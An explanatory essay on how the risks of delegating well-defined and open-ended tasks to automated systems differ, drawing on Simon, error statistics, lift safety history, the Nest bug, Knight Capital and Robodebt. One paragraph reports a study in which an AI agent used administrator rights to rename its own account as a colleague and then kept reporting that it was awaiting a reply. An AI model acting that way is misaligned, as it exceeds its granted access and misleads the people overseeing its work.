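# Delegating open-ended and well-defined tasks to automated systems: how the risks differ

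## What makes a task well defined, bounded or open-ended

Delegating to an automated system means letting a machine carry out a task without a person approving each action. The machine may be a household appliance, a trading program, a benefits calculator or an *AI agent*, which is a language model that plans steps and carries them out with tools such as a browser, a command line or a payment account. The *delegator* is the person or organisation that hands over the task. Delegators sometimes type a wrong figure, write a rule that leaves out a group of people, or connect a machine to more than it needs. Such a mistake may spoil one load of washing, or it may recur in thousands of cases before anyone notices.

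How far a mistake spreads depends a good deal on how precisely the delegator has described the task and how much the system can affect, two properties that people often confuse. In a *well-defined task*, the delegator states the goal, the inputs and the test of success before the work starts. In an *open-ended task*, the system settles the goal, the means or the stopping point. A task is *bounded* if there are limits on what the system can affect and for how long, however precise or vague the instruction is.

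### Simon's distinction

The classic account of precision comes from Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, listed six features that a well-structured problem has to some degree:

1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it.
2. The solver can represent the starting state, the goal and every state in between.
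3. The solver can represent the moves that lead from one state to another.
4. The solver can also represent any knowledge it may pick up on the way.
5. If the problem involves acting on the outside world, the description of what each move does matches the laws of nature with complete accuracy.
6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

An ill-structured problem is one that doesn't meet all the criteria on the list. Simon wanted to show that there is no sharp boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems, and chess is his best example because it appears so well structured. Every position has a best move in principle, but the search is far too large in practice, so a chess program maximises an approximate score instead. This score is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the delegator wants. The move with the highest score may still lose the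 game. The opponent then replies, often unexpectedly, and the program has a new problem to solve. Simon considered a single move well structured but a whole game ill structured.

Designing a house starts as an open-ended task. The client gives the architect a family size and a budget, but there is no test for the right house, and nobody could list in advance every shape and material that might come up. Simon's partial list includes ice and camel's hides. At any given hour, though, the architect is working on something definite, such as a heating system that must keep the house at 70 degrees when it is 5 below outside.

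Simon concluded that hardly any problems in the world are well structured to begin with. People structure them while preparing them for a solver, and how much structure a problem needs depends on the solver's computing power. When an office turns "pay people what they are entitled to" into a formula, someone has to decide precisely what the formula says, and the computer will apply any mistake in it as exactly as it would apply a correct formula.

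### Five questions about openness

Tasks can be more or less structured, so the label "open-ended" is imprecise on its own. Five questions make it more precise. Sorting out the photos on the family computer can serve as an example.

- **Does the instruction state the goal?** "Sort out" could mean removing duplicates, making a folder for each year or choosing pictures for an album.
- **Does it name the object?** "The old photos" leaves open how old, and whether the copies on people's phones count. An *underspecified instruction* is one that leaves out the action, the object or the permitted scope that the delegator has in mind.
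- **Does the delegator know the environment?** Simon contrasted a program that moves blocks in a simulated world, where its information is complete by construction, with a robot in a real setting, whose internal picture always omits something. On the family computer the omission might be a backup service that copies every deletion to every phone.
- **Are the means fixed?** A script that moves files by date works in one way. An AI agent given the same job could write its own script, install a program or email a relative to ask who is in the picture.
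- **Is there a stopping point?** "Remove the duplicates" ends when none are left. "Keep the collection looking its best" does not end, and no limited amount of effort is ever enough for it.

A task's goal, end and means can each be specified or left open independently. "Get me to the airport by nine" has a clear goal and a clear end but leaves the route to the driver. Leaving something open is not always a mistake, since people often delegate work because they do not want to decide the means themselves.

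### Reach, reversibility and verifiability

How much damage a mistake can do depends on the system's *reach*, which is everything the system can change while doing the task, intended or not. A delegator can't determine the possible damage from the five answers.

How precisely a task is defined doesn't determine how far its effects reach. For a family's shared mailbox, the instruction "Delete every message dated before 1 January 2020" specifies the goal, the object, the means and the end, and anyone can check the result. But it also deletes the tax receipts, the only copies of some photographs and other people's letters. "Suggest something nice to write in Grandma's birthday card" is very vague, but if the software can only show a few lines on a screen, the worst outcome is a bad suggestion.

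An agent's reach often comes from its set-up and can't be seen in the instruction. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent working in a simulated software company. It had a clear task, which was to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where a code repository was, copy the repository and start a server. But the agent had logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it used those rights to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It also sent its question to a different colleague, and for the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply. The task didn't require the power to rename accounts, which came from the administrator login.

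*Reversibility* is how fully, quickly and easily someone can undo the effects of an action. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, treats it as a property of the task, separate from uncertainty, complexity and subjectivity. Its irreversible examples are executing a trade, deleting a database and sending an email outside the organisation; its reversible ones are drafting an email and flagging a database entry. Drafting and sending an email may involve the same text and the same instruction, so the difference does not depend on how precisely the task is specified. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using an AI agent, searching a folder for a tuition deadline was fully reversible, but an email to a professor could not be recalled once the agent had sent it. The students also had the agent compare three internship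 offers, which required much judgement but committed them to nothing.

*Verifiability* is how easily and reliably someone can tell whether a task was done correctly. Tomašev and colleagues put mathematical proofs at the easy end and open-ended research at the hard end. A well-defined task can still be hard to verify, because its stated test may be clear but unusable when the work is delivered. For example, no one can confirm on the day a bridge is finished that it will stand for a hundred years.

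One remedy is to split a hard task into pieces that someone can check. *DelegateEval* (2026) describes the DeepMind framework's version, "contract-first decomposition", in which any subtask whose result is too subjective or complex to verify is split again, until automated tests, a formal proof or some other suitable check can establish that each part is complete. This is sensible, but checking every part does not establish that the whole meets its requirements, because parts that people solve one at a time interact, as Simon's example of the architect shows. A late decision about the roof can undo an early one about the heating, and the finished house may break a requirement that it met halfway through. Simon also quotes an account of British battleship design in which some fourteen departments contributed to the final arrangements and settled their conflicts in conference.

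### How automation enlarges a mistake

Repetition is the simplest way to make the total number of errors predictable. Suppose clerks in an office decide 100,000 claims a year, each decision has a 2% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, meaning that one wrong decision doesn't make another more or less likely. The average number of errors is 100,000 × 0.02 = 2,000 a year. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is √(100,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 44, so the count falls between 1,900 and 2,100 in nearly every year.

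Now a program replaces the clerks and applies one rule to everybody. There is a 2% chance that the rule is wrong for everybody. The average is still 2,000 errors a year, but there is a 98% chance of none and a 2% chance of 100,000.

A mistake of this sort is a *common-cause error*, which makes many cases fail in the same way at once. Nuclear engineers have long worried about such errors, because a spare pump doesn't help if the fault that stops the first pump also stops the spare. The criteria in the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System* include two or more failed or degraded components, failures close together in time, and a single shared cause.

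Clerks make 2,000 errors every year because they mistype, skip lines and get tired. Automation removes those slips. If careful testing cuts the chance of a wrong rule from 2% to 0.1%, the program's average falls to 100 errors, a twentieth of what the clerks produce. A wrong rule is also easier to correct once someone has found it, because one change fixes every future case, whereas the clerks' errors are scattered through the files. Testing does not change the worst case, which is still 100,000 errors, but limiting the program's reach does. If the office runs the program on 1,000 claims first and checks them properly before going on, a rule that is wrong for everybody can affect only those 1,000.

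The clerks are probably less independent than the example assumes, because they share a manual, a training course and a manager. Even people who work apart tend to make mistakes in the same places, as Knight and Leveson found in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had students at two universities write 27 programs for the same anti-missile problem, without discussing it with each other, and ran each program on a million random tests. Six programs never failed, and the rest succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. But several programs failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight of the 27 failed together.

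Even a little sharing of this kind greatly increases the variation in the number of errors. If any two decisions have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the error count (the square of the standard deviation) is np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ], where n is the number of cases and p is the chance of error in each. With ρ at only 0.01, the clerks' standard deviation rises from 44 to about 1,400. For the single program, ρ is 1 and the standard deviation is 14,000. The difference between clerks and software is therefore one of degree, though it is large.

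When a task is a chain of steps, a mistake in one step can make the whole task fail. If a task takes 20 steps and each has a 95% chance of success, the whole task succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If a check after each step catches four in five errors and those errors are repaired, the failure rate per step drops from 5% to 1%, and the task's chance of success rises to 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. With the same check, a 100-step task would succeed about as often as a 20-step task without checks.

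All of this assumes that the steps are independent and that a single unrepaired error ruins the result. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, treats independence as a useful baseline, not an established law, and measured results fall both above and below the formula's predictions. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested almost exactly the case above in *APIFlow-Bench*. On chains of 20 subtasks, the formula predicted about 35% for one model, but the model scored 72.7%, partly because the grading did not recheck every intermediate step. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports a model that scored 22.2% where the formula predicted 33.0%.

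The four-in-five check may be the more generous assumption. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents and found that 72% had evidence against the error in the record before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, so the percentages are approximate, and a sample of failures excludes runs in which somebody caught the error in time. Still, having the evidence available is clearly not enough unless someone or something uses it.

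Automation enlarges mistakes in a third way, by removing people who might notice them, often clerks with no official duty to check anything. If a clerk applying a faulty rule has a 1 in 1,000 chance, on each file, of stopping to question it, the probability that somebody has questioned it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, after 1,000 files and over 99% after 5,000. A program can process the same 5,000 files in seconds, and it has no chance of detecting the fault unless its designers foresaw it. The staff who remain may gradually lose the skill or the attention to spot it.

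Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term *zone of indifference* from organisation theory, where it means the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking critically about them. They argue that for present AI systems, the zone covers nearly every request that does not trigger a safety filter or violate a system instruction, and that when agents pass work along a chain, a misunderstanding can spread from the first agent to the last. They want agents to stop and query a request when the context makes it ambiguous. For an ordinary program that applies a fixed rule, the zone covers every input the program accepts.

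People have such zones too. The same paper cites research in aviation and medicine on how steep differences in rank can keep junior staff from voicing a concern about an order. In an office with such differences, the one chance in 1,000 may already be close to zero, so automation would remove a safeguard that barely worked.

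## Thermostats, washing machines and lifts

People have delegated heating, laundry and travel between floors to machines for most of a century, and few think of it as a risk. All three tasks are well defined, but that often does less to keep the risk low than a physical safeguard, such as a steel bolt, or the fact that a mistake would only ruin a jumper.

### A thermostat

A basic room thermostat compares the temperature of the room with a *set point*, the temperature someone has chosen, and switches the heating on or off. If it switched at exactly the set point, tiny fluctuations would start and stop the boiler every few moments. Designers therefore add a *dead band*, a range around the set point in which the thermostat does nothing. With a set point of 20°C and a dead band of 1°C, it follows three rules:

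- Below 19.5°C, switch the heating on.
- Above 20.5°C, switch it off.
- In between, leave the heating as it is.

This loop corrects for an open window or a cold night, because both soon change the temperature reading, but it can't correct a wrong set point. If someone enters 25 when they meant 20, the thermostat will hold the room at 25 just as steadily.

Physical limits and having someone at home keep the mistake small, more than the precision of the instruction does. A house loses heat roughly in proportion to the difference between the temperatures inside and outside. If it is 5°C outdoors, the wrong set point raises that difference from 15 degrees to 20, so the house uses about a third more heat until someone corrects the setting. Usually that happens soon, because the people in the room get hot and turn the thermostat down. In an empty holiday home, the waste continues until somebody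 sees the bill. Even then, the thermostat can't overheat the boiler, which has its own temperature limit.

### A washing machine

A washing machine works through a fixed sequence: lock the door, fill, heat, turn the drum, drain, rinse, spin, unlock. A measurement or a timer ends each step. In a common design, the rising water squeezes the air in a small tube, and at the right pressure a switch cuts the power to the inlet valve. A spring holds the valve shut when the power is off, so a power cut also stops the water. Many machines have a second switch, set to a higher water level, which starts the drain pump if the first switch fails. The motor's power usually runs through a contact in the door lock, so the drum can't turn until the bolt is in place.

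If someone washes a wool jumper on the 60°C cotton programme, the machine runs that programme correctly and the jumper shrinks permanently. Neither the lock nor the water switch prevents this, but the damage is limited to one load, and the machine then stops until someone loads it again. The risk to the jumper is low only because little is at stake. A flooded kitchen or an arm in a spinning drum would be much worse, and the household depends on the valve and the lock to prevent those.

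### A lift

Low stakes can't explain why lifts are safe, since a lift carries people over a drop that could kill them.

Having a well-defined task does help make a lift safe. Passengers can call the car, choose a floor, hold the doors or sound the alarm, but they can't request a higher speed or a floor that doesn't exist. The engineers have anticipated every possible request, so choosing the wrong one is no more dangerous than choosing the right one. Someone who presses 7 instead of 6 loses a minute, and a child who presses every button in a ten-storey building causes at most ten stops.

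Hardware protects lift users from falling and being crushed. A *door interlock* keeps the car still unless the shaft door is shut and locked, and keeps the door locked while the car is elsewhere. In *Results of a Survey of Elevator Interlocks*, a study for the US Bureau of Standards, Oakes and Dickinson (1921) distinguished interlocks from simple electrical contacts, which only stop the car from moving while a door is open. With a contact alone, an ordinary latch is all that prevents someone from opening a door onto an empty shaft, and about 30% of the latches they surveyed were out of order. They also wanted contacts to fail safely, so that a broken one would stop the lift from starting.

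An *overspeed governor* triggers a *safety brake* when a lift car moves too fast. A rope attached to the car turns a wheel, and above a certain speed, spinning weights on the governor swing out far enough to trip the brake. Gray's *A Brief History of Lift Safety Devices 1835-1935* gives 1865 as the date of the first such governor for steam-powered lifts and 1897 as the date of an early brake that clamped the car to its steel guide rails. The governor responds only to speed, so nobody has to foresee why the car might go too fast.

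Elisha Otis's more famous safety catch, which he exhibited in 1854, was meant to stop the car if the hoisting rope failed. It didn't always work. In 1861 a badly fastened rope came loose in a New York factory, and the catch engaged only after the car had fallen from the fifth floor to the second. The shock killed an employee. Otis's son Charles patented the 1865 governor to deal with falls that didn't trigger the catch.

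Interlocks addressed a much more common kind of death. Oakes and Dickinson counted 721 lift deaths in Manhattan between 1907 and 1918. In 87% of them, the victim fell down the shaft or was between the moving car and the sill or door frame. From a wider set of records, they estimated that good interlocks could prevent 73.8% of deaths among the public. Philadelphia already required interlocks on passenger lifts, and in 1918 one passenger and three operators or mechanics died on those lifts. Another 19 people died on the city's other lifts, mostly freight lifts, which weren't required to have interlocks. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of interlocks, because freight lifts were often open platforms, and Elevator World's *Elevator Accidents 1870-1920* (2019) describes workers jumping on and off them while they were moving.

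People also switched the protection off. Oakes and Dickinson looked at 504 landings in uptown New York, mostly in buildings without regular lift maintenance. They found that 29% were unprotected only because someone had thrown the emergency release and left it on. Another 26% were unprotected because of breakdowns. They recommended a release that works only while the operator holds it in position.

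### How lifts lost their operators

Early lift operators opened the doors and brought the car level with each floor by hand. They sometimes got it wrong, according to Henn's *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism* (2015). Push-button lifts that needed no operator appeared in private houses in the 1890s (Gray, *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, Elevator World series). Passengers had to open and close the doors themselves, and the car answered one call at a time.

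In 1925 engineers at Otis filed patents for a system that made automatic lifts practical for more people. The car stopped for everyone going its way, reversed at the top and returned to a parking floor when it had answered all the calls. The same engineers designed versions with an operator for busy buildings, but owners had good reason to prefer lifts without one, which saved on wages. Gray quotes a 1927 estimate that running two lifts day and night took four operators, at a total cost of about $4,000 a year.

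Passengers took longer to persuade. Henn describes people walking into driverless lifts, looking for the operator and walking straight out. In 1945 a strike by New York's lift operators kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs, and building owners then demanded a change. The Atlantic Refining Company's building in Dallas, which opened around 1950, was the first new office building with self-service lifts, according to the Southeastern Architectural Archive (2011). In 1954 the manufacturer Westinghouse introduced a recorded voice that told passengers to press a button. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* quotes a magazine report from that time as saying that operators would keep running many of the new automatic lifts until tenants felt brave enough to press the buttons themselves.

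By then interlocks, governors and automatic levelling were decades old, so machines had taken over the most dangerous parts of the job before the operator left. Automation also created a new hazard, because the powered doors of the 1920s could close on a passenger. In 1931 two Westinghouse engineers patented a remedy, a light beam across the entrance that reopened the doors when someone interrupted it.

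Lifts have become much safer since operators ran them, though the figures are rough. Oakes and Dickinson found press reports of 971 lift deaths in the United States between January 1913 and July 1918, or about 177 a year. Elevator World's *Elevator Accidents 1870-1920 Statistics* calls this method unscientific, and newspapers surely missed some deaths. *Deaths and injuries involving elevators or escalators* (2006) puts the later American total for lifts and escalators at about 30 deaths a year, almost 90% of them from lifts, though the population was much larger by then. Nearly half of those killed were working on or near the equipment, where the protections for passengers don't necessarily apply. These figures don't show how removing operators affected safety, because interlocks and national safety codes spread over the same decades.

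### What depends on the software

Many of the devices that once relied on springs and switches now contain a small computer. The international standard for automatic household controls, IEC 60730, sorts their software into three classes by what depends on it:

- **Class A:** Nobody relies on the software for safety. Renesas' *IEC/UL 60730 Functional Safety for Home Appliances*, a chip maker's guide, gives room thermostats and lighting controllers as examples.
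- **Class B:** The software prevents unsafe operation of the equipment, for example by keeping a washing machine's door locked.
- **Class C:** The software prevents special hazards such as an explosion, for example by controlling a gas burner.

For classes B and C, test engineers examine how the manufacturer developed the software and how the software detects faults in the chip, according to the testing company Intertek (2026). They also check that electromagnetic interference doesn't disable the safety functions. Intertek notes that the standard doesn't explicitly require a risk assessment, a systematic search for what could go wrong.

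The right class depends on the surrounding hardware as well as the code. A related standard for household appliances, from the IEC (2001), required class C wherever a software failure alone would cause a hazard. For example, if a water heater relies only on a program to switch off its heating element, the water boils when the program freezes with the element on. With a mechanical cut-out, a metal disc that snaps into a different shape at 90°C and breaks the circuit, a software failure alone can't boil the water.

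Suppose the program has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sticking in a given year, and the disc has a 1 in 1,000 chance of not working when needed. If the two failures are independent, the chance of both is one in a million. The disc keeps working whatever happens to the program. A second temperature check on the same chip would give much less protection, because a common-cause failure, such as a crash or a bad update, could disable both checks.

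### The Nest update

In December 2015 Nest, a maker of internet-connected thermostats that Google had bought, sent its customers a software update with a bug. The update, version 5.1.3 according to The Register's *Nest thermostat owners out in the cold after software update cockup* (2016), drained the thermostats' batteries, and some then shut down and left the heating off. Nick Bilton, a New York Times writer, had set his to 70°F (21°C) but woke at four in the morning to find his baby's room at 64°F (18°C), as he recounts in *Nest Thermostat Glitch Leaves Users in the Cold*, which NDTV republished.

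Bilton's instruction was clear, and the task was as simple as before. But a mistake by Nest's programmers could affect every thermostat that received the update, whereas a wrong set point affects only one home. 9to5Google's *Nest software bug shuts down smart thermostats for many customers* (2016) reported that all three generations of the device were vulnerable.

It isn't clear how many homes went cold. Bilton wrote of an "untold number", while Higginbotham (2016), in *Nest, the Poster Child for the Smart Home, Is Having Relationship Issues*, counted him among "a select few". Nest said it had fixed the problem for 99.5% of customers, but that figure doesn't show how many had the problem. The remaining 0.5% would be 5,000 of every million customers.

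A small trial before the general release might have caught the bug, but only if it had run for about two weeks, which is how long Nest's co-founder Matt Rogers said the bug took to show up. Repairs were also slow because each thermostat had to be fixed individually. The manual restart took nine steps, including removing the device from the wall and charging it through a USB cable for at least an hour.

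The Nest fault also shows a weakness in treating a room thermostat as class A. Its failure shouldn't make a boiler explode, because the boiler has its own protection. But that protection works by switching the heating off, so it can't help when the fault has left a house without heating. Bilton pointed out that a freezing house can be dangerous for babies and for elderly or ill people, and that pipes may burst while the owners are away. Some homes have a separate frost thermostat, which turns the heating on at about 5°C even if the main thermostat has failed. That would protect the pipes, but the house would still be too cold for a baby.

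### The robot vacuum

A robot vacuum also has a simple task, which is to cover the floor and return to its charger. But unlike a washing machine's drum or a lift shaft, the floor is outside the maker's control, and it may have a loose cable, a sock or dog mess on it.

Suppose the owner schedules a clean for three in the morning and the dog has an accident at two. If the vacuum can't recognise the mess, it drives through it and spreads it over every room on its route. The more thoroughly it covers the floor, the worse the result. A more precise schedule wouldn't have helped, because nobody could have predicted the accident.

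Drop sensors keep most robot vacuums from driving down the stairs, and a closed door confines them to one room. They are also too light and weak to do much harm to a person. Their risk is low mainly because of these limits and because the damage they can do, such as ruining a carpet, costs relatively little. A heavy machine given the same simple instruction, and equally unable to identify what was on the floor, could be dangerous.

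## Knight Capital and Robodebt: exact rules that multiplied a human mistake

Lifts and washing machines have bolts, brakes and switches that work whatever the software does. A program that trades shares or calculates debts has no such safeguards unless someone builds them in. On 1 August 2012, a program at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, spent 45 minutes trading shares that no customer wanted, and the firm lost more than US$460 million. Between 2015 and 2019, an Australian government scheme now known as Robodebt demanded money from more than 400,000 people without proper evidence that they owed it. Both tasks were well defined, to the exact share or dollar.

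### Knight's order router

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in shares listed in the United States. One of its programs, SMARS, passed customers' orders on to the exchanges. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and nobody was selling that many at once, SMARS sent smaller orders until it had bought all 1,000.

The trouble began in 2003, nine years before the loss, when Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers, where an incoming order could still activate it. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the American stock market. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

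Power Peg originally had a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the smaller orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program. Nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked without it. The change had no effect for seven years because nothing used Power Peg.

In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was due to open a new trading programme for small investors on 1 August. Knight wrote code for it that was meant to replace Power Peg. To mark the orders that qualified, the programmers reused a *flag*, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. A "yes" would start the new function on a server with the new code, but it would start Power Peg on a server with only the old code.

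SMARS ran on eight servers. Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring one to. Installing the code in stages didn't help much, because the fault was on the one server that hadn't received it, and the exchange's programme hadn't opened yet.

### Forty-five minutes

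At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, SMARS began processing some early orders, and another Knight system started emailing a group of staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these messages before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alarms, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending small orders no matter how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but SMARS didn't receive that information.

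Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the system went on trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. It was understandable to suspect the new code on its first day of use, but those servers still contained Power Peg, and without the new code the flag activated it there too.

From 212 customer orders, SMARS made about 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies. That is nearly 19,000 trades for each order and about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of the companies. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own, which is called going *short*. The $460 million loss came from getting out of these positions.

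The trades also affected other investors. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10%. Some people trading those shares got a worse price than they otherwise would have, and others got a better one.

### The missing limit

The SEC names several precautions that could have prevented the accident. A second technician could have noticed the missed server, a test in 2005 could have exposed the missing counter, and a proper alarm could have alerted someone to the emails. These precautions address the particular chain of mistakes that Knight made and would do little to limit the loss from a different one.

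Knight had already received a similar warning. In October 2011, after a weekend disaster drill, one of its trading desks kept using test data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but it did not consider whether its other systems could send orders by mistake.

An automatic cap on the firm's total position would have contained the loss whatever the cause. Trades that Knight's system couldn't match to a customer's order went into a holding account with a $2 million limit, but the limit had no effect on trading. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. If they grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within the first second.

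The limit wasn't connected to the program that sent the orders. Knight relied on a monitoring screen, which showed positions only after the trades had happened and fell behind when trading was heavy. The screen didn't display the limits or raise an alarm, so the person watching had to remember each limit. Senior staff noticed positions building up in the account when the market opened, but the account held positions from several sources, and they couldn't quickly tell where the new ones had come from.

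A firm might reasonably set an automatic cap much higher than $2 million to avoid halting proper trading on a busy day. Even a cap of $100 million would have stopped the program after about 40 seconds at the average rate. The loss would have been about $7 million if it had stayed in proportion to the position. The cap would also have to count orders still waiting for a buyer or seller, which Knight's limits for its trading groups left out.

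Because the task was well defined, Knight could also have used a more exact limit. A customer who orders 1,000 shares never needs 1,001, so a program that compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it could have halted trading at the first excess share. The SEC found that SMARS had no such control.

An American rule already required brokers to have automatic controls on their orders. Knight's compliance staff reviewed the firm's controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the rule, but didn't consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

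### How income averaging creates a debt

At Knight, the software did something nobody at the firm intended. Robodebt's software had some faults too, but most of the harm came from a calculation it was meant to perform.

Australia pays income support every fortnight and reduces it when the recipient earns money. The law bases each payment on what the person earned in that fortnight, so that people get help when they need it. The Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, relied on recipients to report their earnings. It could also get figures from the tax office, but these showed what an employer had paid over a longer period, often a whole year.

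The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report by Australia's federal anti-corruption agency, describes how the scheme compared the two sets of figures. In outline, it worked like this:

1. Take the person's income for the year from the tax office's data.
2. Divide it evenly among the fortnights of the year.
3. Compare the result with what the person reported for each fortnight.
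4. If the averaged figure is higher, invite the person to show that they didn't under-report.
5. If they fail to show it, demand repayment.

The second step is *income averaging*. In an invented example, a woman earns A$13,000 in a year by working for 13 fortnights at A$1,000 each. In the other 13 fortnights she has no work and claims a benefit, truthfully reporting that she earned nothing, and she correctly receives the full A$550 each fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150 a fortnight.

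Averaging spreads her A$13,000 across all 26 fortnights, at A$500 each. An income of A$500 would reduce the benefit by (500 − 150) × 0.5 = A$175. The system therefore calculates that she was overpaid A$175 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed for, and it bills her for 13 × 175 = A$2,275, although she owes nothing. The scheme also added a 10% penalty to debts, which would bring her bill to A$2,502.50.

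Averaging sometimes finds a real overpayment. Suppose a man earns A$500 every fortnight of the year but reports only A$300. He receives A$475 each fortnight instead of the A$375 he is due, so he is overpaid by A$2,600 over the year.

| | Worked half the year | Under-reported all year |
|---|---|---|
| Income for the year | A$13,000 | A$13,000 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$500 | A$500 |
| Reported income while claiming | A$0 | A$300 |
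| Debt from averaging | A$2,275 | A$2,600 |
| True overpayment | A$0 | A$2,600 |

Both people have the same income in the tax office's annual figures, and it is more than either of them reported. Even perfect arithmetic can't tell them apart without another piece of information, such as a payslip.

### Reversing the burden of proof

Before Robodebt, government staff looked for that extra information. The overview chapter of the Royal Commission's report on the scheme, which appears in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes the older practice. Each year the department selected about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file and contacted the recipient. If that didn't settle the matter, the officer required the employer to supply more detailed pay records. The department might claim a debt only after these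 checks.

Under Robodebt, the department treated the tax office's figure as correct unless the recipient could show otherwise. This reversed the burden of proof for periods about five years in the past, although the department's website had told people to keep their payslips for only six months. Some employers had since gone out of business, and some recipients were embarrassed to tell a former employer that they had been on benefits.

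The letters omitted the compliance division's telephone number because the planned savings depended on people using the website instead of talking to staff. Many former recipients had moved house or no longer checked their government online account, so they never saw a letter. The system averaged their income and calculated a debt anyway. Others logged in and confirmed the annual income figure, which was often correct, but nobody had warned them that the system would then average it.

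The department could have foreseen much of this. In trials in 2015, only about 40% of the people it wrote to made contact. It launched the full online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating those trials. By 27 January 2017, it had used averaging to claim debts from 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system.

Some of those people had probably been overpaid, though the Commission's overview doesn't estimate how many. The debt notices didn't explain the calculation, so even people who did owe something couldn't find out how much or why. The debts are known to have contributed to the suicides of two young men, according to ACS's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*, and the Commission was confident that there had been other such tragedies.

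### What automation added

A bad rule can do harm without a computer. Government staff had used averaging for years before Robodebt, and ministers defended the scheme by insisting that nothing had changed. The 2015 trials give that argument some support, because staff ran them by hand and still relied on the tax office's figures when people didn't reply.

Before Robodebt, staff used averaging only in limited circumstances, often after the recipient agreed that the average matched their real income, as it does for someone with a steady wage. Robodebt applied it automatically whenever the recipient hadn't supplied other information that the department accepted. An officer who had to contact the recipient would probably have learned about the 13 fortnights without work, and wouldn't have needed unusual judgement to do so, but the scheme's designers had set out to avoid such conversations.

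Automation also greatly increased the number of people affected. Once the online system was fully running, the department sent 20,000 notices a week, about the number of files its staff had previously reviewed in a year. The compliance officers' limited time had unintentionally capped the damage.

Because their time was limited, the officers had also concentrated on the most promising files. The new scheme covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. According to the Commission's overview, the files that staff had already reviewed for those years had probably yielded most of the money. The remaining cases were therefore likely to be weaker, yet they got less scrutiny than the strong ones had. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Commission's report as calling the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm.

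The department could have automated the search for discrepancies and left the decision about each debt to an officer with pay records, but it would have lost much of the expected saving. The government had forecast savings of A$1.7 billion over five years from a package of measures, of which Robodebt was the largest.

### Warnings and legal findings

Australian officials had legal warnings for five years, far longer than the hour and a half Knight's staff had to notice the emails. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required using actual fortnightly income. The 2015 Cabinet proposal didn't mention averaging and stated that no change in the law was necessary.

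In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, examined Robodebt. He concluded that its business rules accurately reflected the law and that it calculated debts accurately from the information available. Ministers then cited his report whenever someone questioned whether the scheme was legal.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal. It classed both acts as serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four people it investigated. It didn't refer the two officials for prosecution because the evidence admissible in a criminal court wasn't strong enough.

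Members of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals found the fault, and in several cases they cancelled a debt because averaged income alone couldn't prove it. The department complied with each ruling for the person concerned but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish these decisions, so other recipients were unlikely to hear of them, and a mistake that affected hundreds of thousands of people in the same way looked like a handful of separate disputes.

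In August 2018 a law firm told the Department of Social Services, in draft advice, that it could not determine benefits by averaging income. The department did not have the advice finalised or act on it. The scheme stopped in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaged income couldn't establish a debt without further evidence. The Federal Court made a declaration to the same effect that month. The Royal Commission later called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

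The department had records of whom it had charged. In 2020 the government announced that it would refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel the remaining debts. A class action settlement added about A$112 million in 2021. After the Royal Commission published documents suggesting that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, two members of the class action sought to appeal, and the government agreed to pay much more. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland announced the new agreement in September 2025 in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*.

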